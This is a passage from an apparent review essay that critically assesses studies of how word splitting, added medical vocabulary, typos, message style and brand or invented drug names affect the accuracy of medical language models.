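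The table gives four measures, each out of 100. The first two compare the meaning of the model's response with that of a reference answer. The third is the share of responses that were valid, and the fourth is the share of valid responses that followed the instructions.

| Model | Measure | Original | Lexical change | Syntactic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | Similarity (BERTScore) | 91.15 | 88.90 | 86.13 |
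| ClinicalBERT | Similarity (sentence vectors) | 88.21 | 84.56 | 83.71 |
| ClinicalBERT | Valid responses | 99.04 | 96.28 | 93.23 |
| ClinicalBERT | Instructions followed | 97.45 | 95.01 | 92.91 |
| BioBERT | Similarity (BERTScore) | 89.12 | 86.10 | 83.72 |
| BioBERT | Similarity (sentence vectors) | 87.11 | 82.02 | 79.11 |
| BioBERT | Valid responses | 98.11 | 95.67 | 93.43 |
| BioBERT | Instructions followed | 97.50 | 94.91 | 90.13 |

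Changing the vocabulary lowered every score, and changing the sentence structure lowered them all further. Taken at face value, this would fit the results on verb agreement, because a new sentence structure can lower a model's score without introducing unfamiliar words. After syntactic changes, the share of valid responses fell by 5.8 points for ClinicalBERT and 4.7 for BioBERT, about as much as for the general model GPT-3.5 (5.0).

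But the encoder results are very hard to interpret. Encoders such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT don't write text and normally need fine-tuning for each task, but Alkaeed used all the models without fine-tuning. The paper does not explain how the encoders produced their answers, or how they could follow an instruction such as returning an answer and an explanation in a set format. The percentages are also odd, since 99.04% of 100 responses is not a whole number.

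The two types of rewording also overlap. Alkaeed's procedure for syntactic changes replaces medical terms with related ones, so these changes don't test structure alone. Some replacements aren't synonyms. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. A model that changes its answer after that replacement may be correctly answering a different question.

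## Whether adding medical words to an existing model repairs the problem

If splitting medical words into fragments harms a model, adding those words to its vocabulary should improve it. Researchers can try this on an existing model, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch with a medical vocabulary. But the model needs further training before it can use the new words, and further training on medical text often helps on its own. A fair test therefore compares the modified model with a copy that gets the same further training but keeps the old vocabulary.

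Studies that add medical words to a model's vocabulary often report shorter inputs, lower costs and better answers. Inputs get shorter almost automatically, because one token replaces several, and this usually lowers costs. Only better answers than the control's are evidence that splitting the words had harmed the model's performance.

### How to add words to a trained model

Developers first have to choose the words. Many use the fragment score, which Hong, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *AVocaDo*, define as:

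fragment score = number of tokens ÷ number of words

A score of 1 means the tokenizer keeps every word whole. Hong and colleagues add frequent pieces from the task's text until the score falls to a chosen limit. They leave out rarer pieces because a model has few chances to learn their vectors.

In *MEDVOC*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2024) start with badly split words and medical terms from sample summaries. They keep only the pieces that are also common in PubMed abstracts, then add other common PubMed pieces. They try 240 combinations of settings and pick the smallest vocabulary whose fragment score is close to the lowest. Counting tokens for all 240 takes a few hours, whereas training a model for each would take about 450 days.

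Next, the developer adds a row for each new token to the embedding table, which holds the starting vector of every token. A model that writes text also needs a row for each new token in its output layer to produce that token.

The new row needs starting values, and the usual choice is the average of the old fragments' vectors. Suppose that each vector has two numbers instead of BERT's 768:

| Fragment | Vector |
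|---|---|
| na | (0.5, 0.1) |
| ##lo | (−0.1, 0.7) |
| ##xon | (0.6, 0.6) |
| ##e | (0.2, 0.2) |

The first numbers add up to 1.2 and the second to 1.6, so dividing by four gives "naloxone" a starting vector of (0.3, 0.4). This average ignores the order of the fragments. In *From Token to Token Pair*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2026) also set the vector's length to half the average length of the model's token vectors. If that average were 0.8, the new length would be 0.4, so they would shrink (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5, to (0.24, 0.32).

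The main alternative to averaging is to start new tokens with random values. *Token Distillation* (2025), which compares starting values for biomedical tokens, treats random values as the lower bound and cites earlier findings that a simple average does about as well as more elaborate methods. But *Medical knowledge representation enhancement in large language models through clinical tokens optimization* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found random values slightly better when adding Chinese medical words to Llama 2. The model's answers scored 0.734 for similarity to reference answers with random values and 0.732 with averages, though the paper's main results give 0.732 for random values too. Li, Tong and colleagues suggest that an average can give a technical term a misleading meaning, which training then has to undo, but the difference is too small to support this.

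Finally, the developer trains the model further. Some developers train only the new vectors. Others also adjust the rest of the model, often with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

### Why a new token can be worse than the old fragments

A trained model can already interpret "naloxone" to some extent. Its vectors for na, ##lo, ##xon and ##e come from training on billions of words, and its layers have learned to combine them. The vector for ##xon, for example, was also trained on every other word that contains it. A new token for the whole word starts without this training. If "naloxone" appears 20 times in the further training, the model has only 20 examples from which to learn how to use the new token's vector.

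Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of leaving new tokens untrained. They added about 5,000 tokens with averaged starting values to two small models, then had the models identify which of 25 conditions each intensive care patient had. F1 fell from 20.1 to 6.4 for Qwen2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 5.0 to 0.7 for the smallest Llama 3. After the researchers trained the new tokens' vectors, the scores rose to 21.8 and 11.4. With the untrained tokens, Qwen2.5 also took 60 minutes instead of 30, although its inputs were about 30% shorter. The researchers attributed the slowdown to confused output.

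Byte-pair encoding creates another problem because it builds words by merging two pieces at a time. Llama 3.1 splits "cholesterol" into cho, le and sterol, so a developer who wants the whole word must also add the intermediate piece "chole". The tokenizer hardly ever uses "chole" once it has "cholesterol", so the model never learns it properly. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization* that adding words to Llama 3.1 this way required about 20% more tokens. Their method, ScafFix, avoids the intermediate pieces by matching the new words first and applying the usual merges only to the remaining text.

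### Early attempts with encoders

In *Investigating the Effect of Lexical Segmentation in Transformer-based Models on Medical Datasets* (2019), Nguyen, Karimi and Xing added common medical prefixes and suffixes to BERT's vocabulary so that it would split "arthralgias" (joint pains) into "arthr" and "algias" instead of "art", "hra", "al", "gia" and "s". They trained the model further on 60 million sentences from medical articles and compared it with a version without the added pieces.

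The added pieces did not help overall. On the inference test, accuracy was 75.1% with them and 79.8% without. On the development data for the same task, it was 79.1% with them and 74.1% without. Averaged across the test and development data for all three tasks, both versions scored 69.3%. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the new pieces hurt performance because the model had not learned them well. They ran each test only once, so the results are stronger evidence of no benefit than of harm.

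Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues describe the gains from such additions as minimal in their follow-up paper, *Cross-Domain Language Modeling*. One reason they give is that the old fragments stay in the vocabulary and still interact with the new ones. A fragment can also belong to unrelated words, such as "hypotension" and "hypocritical", and adding a few medical words does not separate all of its meanings.

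Hong and colleagues had more success in 2021 with AVocaDo, which adds words during fine-tuning using only the task's own text. On the relation extraction test ChemProt, F1 rose from 79.4 to 81.1 for BERT, from 82.2 to 82.7 for SciBERT and from 83.6 to 84.4 for BioBERT.

The fine-tuning data contained fewer than 5,000 examples, so the new vectors could easily have fitted those examples too closely. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues had the model read every sentence twice, once with the old splits and once with the new ones. They then trained it on two penalties:

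total loss = task loss + matching loss

The matching loss is low when the two readings of a sentence produce vectors that are similar to each other and different from those of other sentences. Training on this loss lets the model use what it has already learned about the fragments to learn the new words.

Without the matching loss, BERT with the new words scored 78.5 on ChemProt, about a point below ordinary BERT. The new words alone did not help on medical text, although they did help on computer science papers, news and product reviews. Ordinary BERT had no matching loss, so some of AVocaDo's gain could come from the extra training signal. Chance may also have contributed. The method added 1,600 words for ChemProt, but adding 1,000 gave only 80.4 and adding 2,000 gave 80.2.

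### Medical summaries with a matched control

A model that writes medical text has to produce a split word one fragment at a time, so adding whole words to its vocabulary might help it more than it would help an encoder. MEDVOC tested this on three summarization models. Balde and colleagues added medical words to the models, trained them to write titles for 312,000 PubMed abstracts, and then fine-tuned them on four sets of medical summaries. They trained a control the same way without the new words, and trained another version on news articles instead of PubMed.

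The table shows the three models' average ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary.

| Test set | News training, old vocabulary | PubMed training, old vocabulary | PubMed training, new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (answers from abstracts) | 18.7 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| BioASQ (answers from abstracts) | 42.3 | 43.6 | 46.0 |
| MeQSum (patients' questions) | 50.5 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
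| CHQSum (patients' questions) | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.8 |

Adding the new words raised scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, by 1.1 points on average. This is some of the better evidence that splitting medical words into fragments can do harm. MEDVOC's headline gains are about twice as large because they are measured against the news-trained version. Medical experts judged 88% of MEDVOC's summaries faithful to the source, against 59% for the news-trained version. Because the experts made that same comparison, their ratings can't show how much the new words contributed.

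The gains also don't closely follow the reduction in fragments. In BertSumAbs, which is based on BERT, the new vocabulary cut the number of tokens per medical word by 25%, and scores rose by 1.8 points over the control. In BART, the cut was only 3.5%, but scores rose by 1.5 points. PEGASUS had a similar reduction of 3.1% but gained only 0.2 points.

### New words in larger generative models

Balde and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with larger models. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times the size of Llama 2's, but it still splits medical text more than news, averaging 1.21 tokens per word on PubMed abstracts and 1.07 on news articles.

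Adding a few well-chosen words to a model's vocabulary greatly reduces the number of tokens needed for medical terms. For PubMedQA, ScafFix added 200 tokens to Llama 3.1, and the medical words that the model had previously split went from an average of 2.29 tokens to 1.31. To see whether the summaries also improved, the researchers trained each model further on 20,000 PubMed abstracts, which took about six hours on one graphics processor. A control model received the same training without the new words.

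They used two training schedules, and the table below shows results from the better one for each version. The scores are averages of the published ROUGE-L results on four test sets. The hard cases are the 10% of each test set whose reference summaries contain the most heavily split medical words.

| Model | Cases | Original | Further training only | Further training and ScafFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
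| Llama 2 | All | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| Llama 2 | Hard | 23.4 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | All | 28.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Hard | 24.4 | 26.0 | 26.4 |

The new words made little difference across all cases. They helped more on the hard cases, as one would expect if splitting does harm, but most of the improvement over the original models came from the further training, which accounted for 1.8 of the 2.8 points gained by Llama 2 and 1.6 of the 2.0 gained by Llama 3.1. Each test set has only about 40 to 100 hard cases, so the remaining differences could easily be due to chance.

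Balde and colleagues report more favourable results, partly because they compare the better of two vocabulary methods with a single control. For one version of BioASQ, their main table also gives results from the schedule that suited the control less well. In that table, the best version of Llama 3.1 with new words averages 32.0 over the full test and three hard subsets, compared with 26.8 for the control. Under the other schedule, the control averages 32.2, so the lead disappears.

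Results for other models were mixed. In Qwen2, at least one method of adding words beat both the original model and the control in 7 of 12 comparisons on hard cases. In Mistral, this happened only once. Further training often lowered Mistral's scores, with or without new words.

Medical experts preferred the summaries written with ScafFix. They judged 28 of 30 faithful to the source, compared with 25 of 30 from the original models. They did not rate the control's summaries, so the further training could explain the difference.

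### Clinical tokens in Llama 2

Adding medical words to Llama 2 greatly reduced the length of token sequences and the cost in Medical-LLaMA, a Chinese model. Li and colleagues built a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens from Chinese medical text and merged it with Llama 2's, which has few Chinese entries. The new tokens include the Chinese terms for "diabetes" and "routine blood test".

With the added vocabulary, the average number of tokens per Chinese character fell from 1.52 to 0.74. Llama 2 can read 4,096 tokens at once, so it could now read about 5,500 characters instead of about 2,700. Fine-tuning on 120,000 questions and answers took 4 hours 42 minutes instead of 9 hours 18 minutes. Much of this saving probably comes from better coverage of Chinese in general, so an English medical vocabulary would be unlikely to save as much.

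The answers improved less clearly. Similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.715 for Llama 2 to 0.732 for Medical-LLaMA. Chinese-LLaMA2, which has extra Chinese tokens but no special medical ones, scored 0.713. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers out of 10 and gave Medical-LLaMA 7.5, Chinese-LLaMA2 7.0 and Llama 2 6.3.

Medical-LLaMA and Chinese-LLaMA2 had the same fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fairer. But before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues also trained Medical-LLaMA on medical reference entries and more than 100,000 patient records. They describe no control model that had this training but kept the old vocabulary, so the better answers could come from the medical text, the new tokens or both.

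Adding more tokens did not help further. The average grade was 7.5 with a new vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, 7.4 with 22,000 and 7.2 with 32,000. Li and colleagues suggest that too many whole words can hide useful connections between words. For example, the Chinese word for "treadmill" contains the word for "running", but a model that reads each as a single token has to learn the connection from context.

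### Merging frequent phrases in patient records

Zhu and colleagues' method, MedTPE, aims mainly to make models cheaper to run. It looks for neighbouring tokens that often occur together in patient records and joins them, even across a space. It ranks the candidates as follows:

score = number of occurrences × number of original tokens replaced

MedTPE adds the 5,000 best candidates and removes the same number of rarely used tokens, so the vocabulary stays the same size. It keeps any old token needed to build the new ones. Zhu and colleagues then train only the new vectors, using the original model's answers as the target, so they need no labelled examples.

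The most frequent new tokens for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 include "Heart rate", "olic blood" (from phrases such as "systolic blood pressure") and "mmH" (from the pressure unit mmHg). Much of the saving therefore comes from frequently repeated measurement labels, not from the names of rare diseases or drugs.

The table shows the results of the test with 25 conditions, which uses records from the first 24 hours of intensive care. A valid answer is one in the requested format.

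| Model (billions of weights) | Reduction in input length | Reduction in running time | F1, original → MedTPE | Valid answers, original → MedTPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1) | 32% | 56% | 5.0 → 11.4 | 49% → 87% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 30% | 56% | 20.1 → 21.8 | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 30% | 43% | 18.9 → 17.4 | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 32% | 51% | 17.3 → 16.4 | 100% → 100% |
| Meditron3 (8) | 32% | 38% | 18.3 → 20.4 | 100% → 100% |
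| Qwen2.5 (32) | 27% | 41% | 20.5 → 19.1 | 100% → 100% |

Running time fell more than input length did. One reason is that attention compares tokens in pairs, so an input with 30% fewer tokens has about half as many pairs. A model that answers more directly also writes less, so it finishes sooner.

The evidence that MedTPE improves answers is much weaker. The smallest model's F1 more than doubled, but its share of answers in the requested format also rose from 49% to 87%. Three of the four larger models scored slightly lower with MedTPE. The fourth, Meditron3, which had already received extra medical training, did not.

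Zhu and colleagues gave similar training to models using two rival methods of shortening inputs, but not to the original model with its old tokens. Such a control could show whether the smallest model needed new tokens to improve or whether some training on the task would have been enough.

MedTPE also works on ordinary hospital notes. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 used discharge summaries to predict which patients would return within 30 days, MedTPE shortened the inputs by 27.5% and cut running time from 8.0 to 5.1 minutes. F1 barely changed, going from 29.8 to 30.0.

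The new tokens work better on records from the hospital where they were learned. Zhu and colleagues took tokens and vectors learned from the Boston records in MIMIC-IV and used them on records from Stanford, again to predict which patients would return. The Boston tokens shortened the input to the smallest Llama 3 by 17.8%, compared with 27.5% for tokens learned at Stanford. The model's F1 was 1.4 with the Boston tokens, 9.8 with its original vocabulary and 19.1 with the Stanford tokens. The Boston tokens hurt the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 much less; its scores, in the same order, were 19.7, 20.5 and 20.9.

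## Whether large generative models remain sensitive to medical wording and typing errors

Even the smallest version of Llama 3.1 has about 70 times as many weights as BERT and a vocabulary four times as large. It also learned from far more text, which must include many misspellings. Models like this should therefore cope better than BERT with bad splits and unfamiliar wording. In tests, they still make mistakes when the wording changes, but most of these tests used models from 2023 to 2025. In the studies below that name their models, the newest model tested on typing errors is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, more than two years older than the models in use in late 2026.

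### How newer tokenizers split medical terms

Larger vocabularies have reduced the splitting of medical words but not ended it. Balde and colleagues compared four tokenizers on news articles and PubMed abstracts:

| Model | Released | Vocabulary | Tokens per word, news | Tokens per word, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | about 32,000 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Mistral | 2023 | about 32,000 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
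| Qwen2 | 2024 | about 151,000 | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 128,000 | 1.07 | 1.21 |

All four models use 13% to 20% more tokens per word on the medical text. A larger vocabulary does not always reduce splitting. Qwen2 has the largest vocabulary but splits medical words as much as Llama 2 does. Much of Qwen2's vocabulary probably serves Chinese and other languages.

Llama 3.1's larger vocabulary helps most with the worst splits. In four sets of medical documents, medical terms split into more than three pieces made up 4.9% to 9.1% of words with Llama 2's tokenizer and 2.6% to 5.6% with Llama 3.1's. Llama 3.1's pieces are longer but often no more meaningful. Llama 2 splits "cardiomyopathy", a disease of the heart muscle, into card, iom, y, op, ath, y, and Llama 3.1 splits it into card, i, omy, opathy. Llama 3.1 also splits "corticosteroid" into c, ortic, oster, oid.

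Some models used for search still split the names of common drugs. *MedEIR* (2025) reports that a general model from the company Jina splits "ibuprofen" into ib, ##up, ##ro, ##fen and "amoxicillin" into am, ##ox, ##ici, ##llin.

A few developers of large models have built medical vocabularies. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a generative model whose vocabulary of 133,120 tokens combines a general vocabulary with a medical one. Its developers cite the BioMegatron study as evidence that medical models need their own vocabulary, but that study did not separate the effect of vocabulary from that of model size.

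### Typos, homophones and missing words

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested BlueBERT and two generative models on text with three kinds of deliberate errors: misspelled words, words replaced with others that sound alike ("deed" for "did"), and deleted words. The models judged the mood of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and answered questions about discharge notes. BlueBERT did only the first two tasks because it can't write answers. Each test used 1,000 samples. The article's main text calls the generative models just "GPT" and "Llama", so it is unclear how old they are.

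Joshi and colleagues report that performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases, and they conclude that the models are notably robust. But the 270 cases are not separate tests. There were 72 combinations of model, task, type of error and amount of error, and the researchers counted each one three or four times using different measures, such as precision, recall and F1. They also give one result for each combination:

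| Error | Improved | Less than 5% worse | 5% to 50% worse | More than 50% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Counted this way, the share of cases that improved falls from 14% to 7%, but the share that improved or stayed stable is still 56%. The typo results are reassuring because the error rates were so high, at 10%, 30% and 50%. (The article describes these in one place as shares of characters and in another as shares of words.)

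Missing words did the most harm, even though they add no fragments. The harm from typos and homophones did not differ significantly, although most homophones are ordinary words that a tokenizer would keep whole. This suggests that lost or misleading information matters more than splitting. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers changed at most 30% of words to homophones.

The generative models were no more robust than the encoder. On the two classification tasks, BlueBERT's scores improved or stayed stable in 44 of 72 measurements, compared with 36 for GPT and 34 for Llama. BlueBERT had the advantage of fine-tuning on each task, while the generative models had only five examples in the prompt.

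Altering the wording can also improve a model's answer. The model classed one abstract about gallbladder cancer under neoplasms (tumours), but the correct label was "digestive system disease". When the researchers altered words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the correct label. Either label would be reasonable for this abstract, so the switch is weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge. In question answering, scores tended to fall as medical terms made up a larger share of the altered words.

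In an earlier study, *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) also found that typing errors did little harm. GPT-4's scores on 100 questions testing its tolerance of errors did not change significantly from those on the original versions. Its scores fell more when they put questions into colloquial English or Chinese.

### How the style of a message changes medical advice

Tests that use multiple-choice questions or labels can miss changes in advice. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, June 2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med on altered versions of 61 fictional cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Each cancer case paired a patient's question with a patient summary written by GPT-4. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get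 a test or other resource. The models tested are two to three years older than those in use in late 2026.

To simulate typos, the researchers inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, which would affect about one in seven five-letter words. Other edits added spaces, changed capitals and punctuation, or made the patient sound more dramatic ("colourful") or less certain. The models answer partly at random, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the original message again. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers cases where the model switched to suggesting managing at home although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care.

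| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly advised less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Most changes in advice after typos were therefore not harmful errors of this kind. Typos also changed advice about visiting a clinician by 3.1 points, but the 1.1-point increase in wrongly discouraged visits was not significant. Some answers got worse while others got better, so the models' overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but the worse advice would still be a problem for the patients who received it.

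These results do not suggest that splitting is the main cause. Writing a message in capitals gives nearly every word different tokens, and usually more of them, yet it changed the advice least. Replacing full stops with exclamation marks leaves every word intact, but it changed the advice almost as often as typos did.

The results for extra spaces are less reliable. In the published example, the altered message also contains the stray word "male" twice, although the patient is a woman. If this happened in other messages, the test changed more than the spacing, which might help explain why the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones after this change.

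Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology, each with a clear correct answer. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when the models read a written case and by 6.5 points in a multi-turn conversation. Exclamation marks lowered it by 5.2 and 7.6 points, respectively. In tests by Moradi and colleagues, ClinicalBERT was similarly sensitive to small changes in the text.

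People's advice varies too. A follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), asked 36 medical students to judge 800 original and altered cases, with three students reading each. The students agreed with each other only modestly, and less often than the models did. Changes in gender and style affected the models' advice more, while the students were more sensitive to cases that a language model had rewritten as conversations or summaries. The study used the same generation of models and did not test typos.

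### Misspelled drug names

Some drug names differ by only one letter, such as "Lodine" (a brand name of the painkiller etodolac) and "iodine". A model that silently corrects a misspelled name may therefore choose the wrong drug.

In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise that a drug name is misspelled. They took 69,824 names from RxNorm, a standard American list of drugs, and used a program to introduce typos. They also used names from a nursing home database, which contained real errors such as "Zorfan" for "Zofran" and "simethacone" for "simethicone".

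BERTDrug and CharBERTDrug are fine-tuned versions of El Boukkouri and colleagues' medical BERT and CharacterBERT models. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much splitting matters. The table shows F1 scores for drug names that did not appear in the training data.

| Test names | BERTDrug (fragments) | CharBERTDrug (letters) |
|---|---|---|
| RxNorm, artificial typos | 85.9 | 83.3 |
| Nursing homes, generic names | 74.7 | 80.3 |
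| Nursing homes, brand names | 57.8 | 57.7 |

Reading words letter by letter helped with real errors in generic drug names, made no difference for brand names, and gave slightly worse results on artificial typos. Splitting words into fragments may even help with misspellings, because an unusual sequence of fragments can be a sign of one.

Lu and colleagues then compared the encoders with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On 2,000 RxNorm drug names, GPT-4o scored 72.1, compared with 85.5 for BERTDrug and 83.1 for CharBERTDrug, but the encoders had trained on typos from the same program that generated the test typos. On 200 drug names from nursing homes, GPT-4o did better than the encoders on most measures, including F1, although it raised more false alarms.

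Brand names were the hardest because they follow few spelling patterns. Of the 99 correctly spelled nursing home drug names that every specialised model and baseline flagged as misspelled, 73 were brand names, such as "Veozah". These false alarms limit the use of such detectors for cleaning up notes before a generative model reads them. If 10 of every 1,000 names were misspelled, CharBERTDrug would find about 8 of them and also flag about 156 correct names, based on its rates on the full set of nursing home names.

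The test gave GPT-4o each name alone, whereas a real note usually mentions the patient's condition or the dose. It also doesn't show what happens when a model misses an error, since the model might still identify the drug the writer meant.

### Brand and generic names

A drug's brand name can be harder for a model than its generic name even when both are spelled correctly. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in 726 multiple-choice questions from the medical exam collections MedQA and MedMCQA. Doctors checked the replacements and removed questions where the new name did not fit. The correct answers stayed the same, so a lower score means more wrong answers.

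| Model | Original questions | With brand names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 60.0 | 54.0 | −6.1 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 76.6 | 69.7 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2 (72 billion) | 76.6 | 72.8 | −3.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1 | 81.6 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 87.4 | −2.9 |

The average drop was about 4 points. For GPT-4o, the new names led to about 21 more wrong answers on the 726 questions. These models were current in June 2024, more than two years ago. Some scores for commercial models are also doubtful. GPT-3.5 supposedly got 97.3% of the original questions right, more than the newer and stronger GPT-4 (92.0%).

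Splitting is unlikely to explain most of the drop. When Gallifant and colleagues asked the larger models directly which brand name matched which generic name, the models answered more than 97% correctly. They could therefore match the names despite any bad splits, but did not always apply those matches in a longer question. The researchers did not compare how the tokenizers split brand and generic names.

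Brand names are also much rarer in training text. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model may therefore be able to match a drug's brand and generic names but have been trained on few sentences about side effects or treatment that use the brand name.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised exam questions, because 99% of the MedQA test and 34% of the MedMCQA test overlapped with the Dolma training data. Scores fell more on MedMCQA, despite its smaller overlap, and they think this is because heavy exposure to MedQA protected the models. The evidence for memorisation is weak. A version of the open model OLMo trained only on Dolma scored 31% on MedQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it can't have memorised many answers.

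The results for models fine-tuned on medicine fit memorisation better. Fine-tuning raised one version of the smaller Llama 3 from 60% to 85% on the original questions, but its score fell by 15 points when the names changed, about twice the ordinary version's drop. Much of the improvement may have come from learning the style or content of the exams.

This matters most for patients, who often use brand names. Chatbots also use brand names more with patients than with clinicians. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, found that among answers mentioning the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name "Zoloft" appeared in 16.5% when the user was a clinician and 35.3% when the user was a patient. The audit found similar differences for two other drugs. It did not test whether the advice was worse with brand names.

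### Guessing a drug's class from its ending

The ending of a drug's generic name often indicates its class, as in "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far models rely on these endings by inventing drug names such as "dimicillin". Their ten models include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both from the second half of 2025, and MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from 2026. These three are the newest models in these studies of drug names.

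The models often treated invented drugs as real. In one multiple-choice test, the options were the definition that fitted the name's ending, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". The models were more likely to choose the matching definition when the invented name had a real ending than when the ending was also invented. Larger models did this more on this test, presumably because they have learned more about the endings. The researchers also checked 70 answers that described invented drugs as real, and 79% contained facts about actual drugs.

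For real drugs, Mo and colleagues measured how much a model relied on the ending:

ending score = (P(real ending only) − P(neither part real)) ÷ (P(full real name) − P(neither part real))

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct definition. If P is 0.9 for "ampicillin", 0.7 for "dimicillin" and 0.1 for the nonsense word "dimiglimto", the score is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75, so the ending alone produces three quarters of the effect of the full name. The researchers averaged the score over ten invented versions of each name.

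Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026) summarises the results for the third generation of OLMo, which Ai2 developed. The model's answers seemed to be based mainly on the name's ending for 12% to 18% of drugs, depending on the task, and showed little sign of specific knowledge for another 51% to 59%. For drugs that appeared more often in the training text, the answers tended to depend more on the whole name.

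Relying on endings can cause errors. OLMo confused "antazoline", an antihistamine, with "naphazoline", a decongestant, and described the wrong mechanism. A misspelling that leaves the ending intact could cause the same kind of mistake, where the model identifies the right class but the wrong drug. Asking the models to reason before answering made them more cautious about invented drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

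Mo and colleagues also tested whether this behaviour is explained by how the tokenizer splits a drug name. For each drug, they measured how far the tokenizer's cuts were from the boundary between the stem and the ending, and how many more tokens it used than an ideal split would. Neither measure was significantly related to the ending score in any of the three models on either of the two tasks. This is the most direct test of splitting among these studies of generative models, but it used models with only 7 billion weights and measured reliance on endings, not accuracy.

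None of these studies shows whether a generative model's errors on misspelled text come from the splitting or from the wrong letters themselves. An experiment could separate the two by giving a model the correctly spelled name "naloxone" but forcing the tokenizer to split it into as many pieces as a misspelling would produce. Busigin and Pinter have already split everyday words artificially in this way. If the model answered medical questions correctly with the forced split but not with the misspelling, the wrong letters would be the cause of the errors, not the number of pieces.
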